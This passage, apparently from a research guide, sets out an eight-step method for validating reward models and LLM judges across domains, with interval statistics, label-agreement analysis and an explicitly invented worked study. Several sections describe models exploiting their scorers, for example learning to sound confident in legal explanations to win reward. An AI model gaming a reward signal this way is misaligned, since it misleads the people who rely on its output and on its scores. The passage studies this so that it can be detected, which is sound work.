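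The science result depends heavily on what counts as better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the trained model lower marks for appropriateness but nearly always preferred its answers overall. Those answers were more complete and less focused, and the judge seems to have given completeness more weight when it compared whole answers. The gain in writing is also hard to interpret, because the four standards don't measure originality or style, and no human readers rated the stories.

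Each model in this experiment trained on criteria written for its own domain. The results show that even these criteria can reward the wrong behaviour once a model trains on them. Checking a scorer's accuracy on existing answers would probably miss this, so a validation protocol needs a separate test of optimisation. The experiment doesn't test whether a scorer transfers from one domain to another.

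A common safeguard is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. In the medical experiment, the strongest penalty brought the physicians' score back up to 49.3, but the score on the type of criteria used in training reached only 28.4, so the model had learned little. In Raychev and colleagues' story experiments, weaker penalties worked better, with the reference judge's peak rating rising from 357 under the strongest penalty to 1,122 under the weakest. The two studies used different training methods and scorers, so domain alone may not explain the contrast, but a developer can't assume that a penalty that was safe in one setup will be safe in another.

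## How should a scorer be validated across domains?

A scorer can fail in a new domain in several ways, and a single accuracy figure will miss most of them. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) observe in *LLJ Cards* that people often assume earlier studies have validated a judge, and then use it on new tasks without testing it again. Proper validation takes eight steps, and their order matters because early mistakes are hard to repair later.

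### Step 1: State the claim

The data a researcher needs depends on the claim being tested. Preference pairs are enough to test a claim about ranking. Comparing scores across domains also requires ratings on a shared scale, and testing a claim about optimisation requires outputs from a model trained to increase the score.

The claim also has to name the domains it covers. Claiming that a scorer works on eight tested kinds of writing is very different from claiming that it works on untested kinds, even if both claims rest on the same data. To claim that it works on untested kinds, the researcher should write down the population the claim covers, for example all short written work in English that people are paid to judge, and list as many domains in it as possible.

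*LLJ Cards*, a set of 45 questions on five cards, is useful at this stage. The cards cover the context, the criteria, early trials, the final judge and its evaluation, with questions such as who the evaluation is for, what the criteria miss and whose values the criteria embed. Chehbouni and colleagues developed the cards around summarisation, safety and data labelling, but did not test whether using them leads to better judges. The cards also do not cover how many domains a general claim requires, which is a statistical question.

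### Why domains are the sample

Suppose a researcher tests a scorer on 200 pairs from each of ten domains. Accuracy averages 0.68 across the domains, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Treating the 2,000 pairs as one sample gives a 95% interval of about 0.66 to 0.70, but this interval applies only to new pairs from the same ten domains.

Psychologists have known about this mistake since at least 1973, when Clark described it as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, according to *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026). Researchers commit the fallacy when they treat the particular words in an experiment as if no others mattered. For example, an experiment might find that people read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. Testing more people makes the result more certain for those 40 words, but the result might be different with another 20 nouns. Forster and Dickinson's simulations in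 *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* showed that tests allowing for only one source of variation can, in extreme cases, produce false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

Yarkoni extends the criticism to most of psychology in *The generalizability crisis* (2020). Researchers routinely allow for differences between people, but rarely for differences between the stimuli, tasks or research sites they also want to generalise over. Language-model research has the same problem. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) lists the choice of tasks as a source of random variation in leaderboards, and estimates how much results vary between languages.

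Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, requires researchers to decide which conditions are samples from a larger set. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats its writing tasks and raters as random, meaning they are such samples. It treats the two types of task as fixed, so its conclusions apply only to those types. Domains are likewise fixed if a claim about the scorer covers only the ones tested, and random if it covers new ones.

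When domains are random, the uncertainty in the average accuracy has two parts:

variance of the average = τ²/D + e²/(D × n)

Here D is the number of domains, n is the number of pairs in each, τ² is the true variance in accuracy between domains, and e² is the variance of a single right-or-wrong verdict (about 0.22 at this accuracy). Adding pairs shrinks only the second part. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes a similar point about judge models, whose disagreement adds error that more test items cannot remove.

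In the example, sampling error from using 200 pairs per domain accounts for about a sixth of the observed variance between domains, so collecting ten times as many pairs would reduce the standard deviation only from 0.080 to about 0.074.

The researcher can then calculate two intervals from the average m and the standard deviation s:

interval for the average = m ± t × s/√D

interval for the next domain = m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/D)

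The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with D − 1 degrees of freedom. It is larger for three domains (4.30) than for ten (2.26) because three domains give a poorer estimate of the spread.

| Domains tested | 95% interval for the average | 95% interval for the next domain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.48 to 0.88 | 0.28 to 1.08 |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.74 | 0.49 to 0.87 |
| 30 | 0.65 to 0.71 | 0.51 to 0.85 |

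With ten domains, the scorer is clearly better than chance on average, but it could still be slightly worse than chance in the next domain. Testing more domains narrows the interval for the average towards zero width, but the interval for the next domain never gets much narrower than 0.52 to 0.84, because the domains themselves differ.

The second interval assumes that the domains are independent random draws from the population, that their accuracies follow a bell curve, and that the next test will use about as many pairs as the earlier ones. The upper limit of 1.08 shows that the bell curve can't be exactly right. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* stresses that such intervals depend on the bell-curve assumption, so the scale matters. On a log-odds scale, which keeps accuracy between 0 and 1, the interval is roughly 0.47 to 0.84 for ten domains and 0.25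 to 0.93 for three, so three domains are too few on either scale.

Medical researchers use a related formula from *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* to predict the range in which a new study's result is likely to fall. The formula separates sampling noise from real differences between studies. A 95% interval of this kind covers 95% of new results only on average. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) shows that when there are few studies, most intervals cover nearly all new results, but some cover far fewer.

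The assumption that domains are drawn at random is the hardest to defend, because nobody has a complete list of the domains in which people judge quality. A researcher who picks domains for convenience can still calculate the interval, but it then applies only to new domains that are convenient in the same way.

### Step 2: Vary the content and the criterion separately

The researcher should draw domains at random from the list, because those with public data are disproportionately online forums. Hand-picking a varied set is also unreliable, since Yue and colleagues grouped domains by apparent similarity and still found poor transfer within the chat group.

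To separate content shift from criterion shift, the researcher can have two groups judge the same pairs: people applying the standard the scorer was trained on, and people applying the new domain's own standard. This gives three accuracies:

- A₀, on new pairs from the training domain
- A₁, on the new domain's pairs, labeled by the training standard
- A₂, on the same pairs, labeled by the domain's own standard

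The loss from content shift is then A₀ − A₁, and the loss from criterion shift is A₁ − A₂. This works only if the two sets of labels are about equally reliable. If poetry editors agree with one another less than the general labelers do, A₂ will be lower even if both groups apply the same standard.

### Step 3: Get labels from the people whose judgement counts

Annotators' expertise can change the labels they give. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which annotators familiar with gang-related activity disagreed strongly with those who were not. For poems, the right labelers might be editors, or ordinary readers if the claim is about what readers enjoy.

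At least three people should judge each pair, and the researcher should keep their individual verdicts, because the agreement between them limits what a scorer can achieve. If each expert independently matches a shared underlying verdict with probability q, two experts agree with probability:

a = q² + (1 − q)²

If two experts agree on 70% of pairs, q, the probability that an expert picks the better item, is about 0.82. A perfect scorer would match a single expert about 82% of the time and the majority of three experts about 91% of the time. A scorer can therefore exceed the 70% agreement rate, which people often treat as a ceiling.

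The same 70% agreement can also arise from two opposing standards. Suppose half the editors favour formal verse and half favour experimental verse. Two editors agree on 90% of pairs if they are in the same camp and 50% if they are not, so two random editors still agree on 70%. But no scorer can now match a random editor more than about 72% of the time. The researcher can detect the camps by checking whether the same editors consistently agree with each other, and should then treat them as two domains.

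When Chen and colleagues had annotators label edits to scientific claims, they set a minimum agreement of 0.75 before starting. Setting the minimum in advance stops researchers from adjusting it to suit the results. If researchers discard every pair that experts disagree about, only the easy pairs remain, so any claim based on them should be limited to clear differences in quality. If experts don't agree more often than chance, even after the researcher has looked for groups of experts who agree with each other, the domain has no shared standard for a scorer to learn.

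### Step 4: Match the pairs

Both pieces in a pair should answer the same brief, have similar lengths and styles, and be free of obvious errors. Otherwise a scorer might succeed just by counting words.

Matching answers on length can also introduce a bias toward shorter ones. RewardBench limited the length of the better answers, and as a result the shorter answer was the better one in more than half of the pairs. It is safer to make the better piece the longer one in half of the pairs, and then check that a predictor using only surface features has an accuracy close to 50%.

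The source of the texts also matters. Chen and colleagues note that labels leak when they are based on how a text was produced, for example if every human text counts as good and every AI text as bad. In Nyoma's lie-detection experiment, where all the lies shared a template, a probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.965 at every layer of the model. Such uniformly high scores are a reason to suspect that the probe relies on a surface cue in the text.

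Matching pairs too closely can also remove the differences that the scorer should judge. Style is part of what makes a poem good, and correctness is most of what makes a code change good, so removing all differences in either would leave little to judge. The researcher should use matched pairs to test whether the scorer detects anything beyond surface features, and keep a second sample of unmatched pairs, as they occur in practice, to see how it would perform in use.

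### Step 5: Fix every choice, then fill the transfer matrix

A transfer matrix, like the ones Le and colleagues filled in for helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, shows how well training on each domain works for each of the others. A leave-one-domain-out test trains on all domains but one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each domain. This comes closer to practice, where a developer would train on everything available and hope that it covers the next domain. If two domains are closely related, such as poems and song lyrics, the researcher should also try leaving out both together.

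To interpret a result, it helps to place it between two reference points. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses:

retention = (domain left out − untrained model) / (all domains included − untrained model)

Each term is measured on the domain in question. A value of 100% means that leaving the domain out of training did no harm, and 0% means that training on the other domains didn't help. In the paper's experiment, a classifier trained on two domains was tested on a third. It kept 58–86% of the improvement in reliability (how closely its stated probabilities matched the actual frequencies) but effectively none of the improvement in resolution (how well it separated cases with different outcomes). A scorer used for ranking needs the improvement in resolution, and an overall error figure could easily hide its absence.

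The researcher has to choose the layer, the prompt, the threshold and the stopping point before seeing any labels from the test domain. Otherwise the domain isn't held out. Suppose a probe has no skill at any of 32 layers, and the researcher tests them all on 100 pairs and reports the best. If the layers' errors were independent, the best would score about 60% by luck. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation would be smaller, but it could still make a failed probe look successful.

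Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method for generalising to new domains is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. When they tested nine algorithms on seven datasets under consistent conditions, ordinary training on the pooled data did as well as the best specialised methods. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies such a rule. It trains a probe on 350 questions from one domain, picks the layer and threshold using another 50 from the same domain, and then tests the probe on 100 questions from a new one. But GPT-4o supplied the target labels, so the test measures agreement with GPT-4o.

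Accuracy at a fixed threshold can vary widely between domains. *Latent Undertow* (2026) left out each of 29 datasets in turn and tested several kinds of probe at a threshold of 0.5. The standard deviation of accuracy across datasets was 0.25 to 0.30, compared with 0.01 in ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets before splitting them. Accuracy depended more on which dataset was left out than on the kind of probe. Part of the spread probably comes from the threshold rather than the ranking, since only seven of the datasets had enough examples of both classes to calculate an AUROC. Across those seven, one probe's AUROC averaged 0.814, with a standard deviation of 0.164.

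### Step 6: Compare the scorer with simpler and better alternatives

An accuracy of 65% could be good or useless, depending on how other methods do on the same pairs. The researcher should compare the scorer with chance, a baseline that uses only surface features, a probe on a text encoder, a prompted judge and the in-domain ceiling. The surface baseline and the probe should be trained on the same data as the scorer. The judge's prompt should state the domain's criterion, because the judge's result shows whether the scorer is worth using at all.

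The researcher should compare methods pair by pair, because two methods that both get 65% may be right about different pairs. If the surface baseline beats the scorer in one domain, a good average across domains doesn't show that the score transfers to that domain.

### Step 7: Test discriminant validity, selection and optimisation

Researchers can check discriminant validity with the multitrait-multimethod matrix or, more directly, with edits that change one quality at a time. Chen and colleagues recommend that any report of how often a judge's verdict changes after relevant edits also include how often it stays the same after irrelevant ones, since a judge that changes its verdict at random would do well on the first measure.

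The next test is selection. The scorer picks from several competent drafts of the same brief, and experts judge its picks. Optimisation comes last because it is the most expensive test and there is little point in running it if the scorer fails at selection. The researcher trains a model on the score for as long as a developer would, then asks experts to compare the model's work from before and after this training, without telling them which is which.

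### Step 8: Publish the worst domain beside the mean

A validation report should give results for each domain separately, because a developer who plans to use a scorer on poems needs the result for poems. The lowest result is partly due to chance. If a scorer's true accuracy were 62% in all of eight domains, with 400 pairs tested in each, the lowest result would still average about 58.5%. The lowest result also tends to fall as more domains are tested, so the report should state the number of domains beside it. Testing the scorer on a second set of pairs from the worst domain would show how much of the shortfall was real.

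Medicine offers a good model for validating a scorer across domains. Snell, Hua and colleagues (2016), in *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data helped externally validate the performance*, estimated the probability that a prediction model would perform well in a new population. Performing well meant having a C statistic (a measure of ranking closely related to AUROC) of at least 0.7 and well-scaled predictions. For a model of breast cancer mortality, the probability was 0.67 if doctors first adjusted the baseline risk to the new population and 0.22 if they didn't. Average calibration was excellent for both models they studied, so the average alone would have hidden the low probability of performing well without adjustment.

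*Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends reporting the expected share of new studies beyond a meaningful threshold. For the scorer tested on ten domains, accuracy would fall below 0.60 in about 18% of new domains. That is easier to act on than a prediction interval from 0.49 to 0.87.

Some popular statistics don't belong in the report without a comparison, because they mainly describe the test material. Zhu showed this for internal consistency and found the same problem in two other statistics from test theory. The table shows results for Claude Haiku 4.5 checking short science answers, which pass if they contain at least five of ten required elements.

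| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Error-free verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of pass-or-fail decisions that are correct | 0.928 | 1 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |

The dependability index and Livingston–Lewis accuracy don't require correct labels, but neither can show how accurate the judge is, because the judge scores higher than a perfect scorer on both. The dependability index depends on how far the answers' scores lie from the pass mark. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates whether an answer would still deserve the same result with a wider set of required elements, which is useful for evaluating the checklist but not the judge.

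Zhu recommends describing the test material, printing each statistic next to its value on error-free labels, keeping the dependability index apart from any accuracy figure, and reporting both kinds of error separately. Neither statistic would show that the judge in this test was lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the missing elements and rejected only 0.1% of those present.

Validation also needs to count failed outputs. The judge's output was unusable for 30 of the 210 answers, and counting those as wrong decisions lowers its accuracy from 0.928 to 0.795. Zhu tested only one small judge on artificial answers to 15 questions, so these error rates may not apply elsewhere. The argument about the statistics doesn't depend on them.

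### An invented study

The following study and its figures are invented to show how the steps fit together. A researcher has a reward model that was trained on general helpfulness preferences and ranks 78% of new helpfulness pairs correctly. The researcher lists 40 kinds of short written work, draws eight at random and collects 400 matched pairs for each. Three general labelers judge which piece in each pair is more helpful to the person who asked for it, and three experts judge which is better by the standards of their field. The majority decides each label.

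| Domain | Accuracy on helpfulness labels | Accuracy on experts' labels | How often two experts agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recipes | 75% | 74% | 82% |
| Legal explanations | 74% | 72% | 85% |
| Code changes | 71% | 70% | 84% |
| Proofs | 65% | 64% | 95% |
| Research proposals | 72% | 61% | 68% |
| Short stories | 73% | 56% | 72% |
| Jokes | 70% | 55% | 65% |
| Poems | 72% | 44% | 70% |

The scorer's accuracy on the experts' labels averages 62% across domains, with a 95% interval of 54% to 70%, so on average it transfers significantly better than chance. But the interval for its accuracy in the next domain runs from 37% to 87%, and about 15% of new domains would fall below 50%. These results don't support using the scorer on an untested kind of writing.

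The comparisons show what is happening in each domain. All figures are accuracies on the experts' labels.

| Domain | Surface baseline | Text encoder | Prompted judge | Trained on the other seven | In-domain ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recipes | 56% | 65% | 77% | 76% | 79% |
| Legal explanations | 57% | 64% | 79% | 76% | 80% |
| Code changes | 54% | 59% | 84% | 73% | 82% |
| Proofs | 51% | 53% | 88% | 66% | 81% |
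| Research proposals | 60% | 60% | 66% | 64% | 68% |
| Short stories | 54% | 55% | 66% | 64% | 70% |
| Jokes | 52% | 54% | 60% | 58% | 64% |
| Poems | 48% | 46% | 61% | 62% | 66% |

For recipes and legal explanations, the scorer clearly beats the surface baseline and the encoder and comes fairly close to the ceiling. This supports a claim that it can rank work in those domains. It also ranks code changes reasonably well, but the prompted judge is 14 points better, so a developer would need another reason to use the scorer, such as cost.

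Proofs are an example of content shift. The scorer's accuracy is low by both standards, so it can't identify the more helpful proof either. Training on proofs raises accuracy to 81%, so adding them to the training data should help.

For research proposals, the conclusion depends on the baseline. The scorer keeps 61% of the in-domain scorer's advantage over chance, but only about an eighth of its advantage over the surface baseline. The researcher therefore can't claim that the scorer measures anything more than a proposal's length and wording.

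On stories and jokes, the scorer does well on the helpfulness labels but poorly on the experts' labels, which shows a criterion shift. Labels from editors and comedians might fix this, but more helpfulness data wouldn't.

On poems the scorer does worse than chance (95% interval 39% to 49%), which suggests that it gives higher scores to something poetry editors dislike. Reversing its scores would give 56% on these pairs, but the researcher would be choosing to do so after seeing the labels and would have to test the reversed scores on new poems. Training on the other seven domains raises accuracy on poems to 62%. Leaving stories and jokes out of the training data as well lowers it to 52%, so most of the improvement came from related kinds of writing. This is evidence of features shared within creative writing, but not of features shared by all good work.

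The researcher then runs the remaining tests on recipes and legal explanations. Each selection test uses 200 briefs, each with four competent drafts, and each training test compares 200 pairs of answers.

| Test | Recipes | Legal explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score falls when an edit introduces an error | 83% | 58% |
| Score rises when an edit adds a confident closing sentence | 55% | 81% |
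| Scorer picks the experts' favourite of four drafts | 43% | 39% |
| Experts prefer the model trained on the score | 63% | 38% |

In the ranking test, the scorer did almost equally well on recipes and legal explanations. But on legal explanations it responds more to confidence than to errors, and a model trained on it learned to sound confident. The results support using the scorer to train a model that writes recipes, for about as long as the researcher did. For legal explanations, they support using it only to choose among ordinary drafts. They don't support a common threshold, because nobody rated the two kinds of text on a shared scale.

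### Cost and contaminated data

The invented study's test pairs would need 9,600 expert labels. At four minutes each and $60 an hour, these would cost about $38,000. Training data for the in-domain ceilings would add $32,000, assuming another 1,000 pairs per domain with one label each. A researcher with less money could estimate the ceiling in only a few domains, or use a current model as a prompted judge to roughly estimate what is achievable.

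Cutting the number of pairs usually does less harm than cutting the number of domains. In the earlier example, where the average was 0.68, testing 2,000 pairs split across ten domains gives an interval of about ±6 points for the average. Splitting the same pairs across 40 domains would narrow it to ±3, and using only four would widen it to ±12. But using 40 domains means recruiting experts in 40 fields, and 50 pairs per domain are too few to draw firm conclusions about any one of them.

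A small pilot can prevent the most expensive mistakes. Chehbouni and colleagues recommend testing a judge on a small set of random and difficult cases, and revising its instructions before paying for the full evaluation. Researchers should then leave the pilot cases out of that evaluation, because they have adjusted the judge to fit those cases. Checking how unlabeled work varies, as one does to compute the Mahalanobis cosine, costs even less.

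Public data saves money but may be contaminated. A language model trained on prize announcements, reviews and upvoted answers may recognise a famous story instead of judging it. Leaving a domain out of the preference training doesn't prevent this, because those pages were already in the model's pretraining data. One check is to give the model only the title and author of each piece. If it can predict the verdicts from those, the pairs are unsuitable for validation.

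Newly commissioned work with unpublished verdicts is safer, but only until someone publishes it. The researcher should therefore keep some pairs in every domain unpublished for testing later versions of the scorer.
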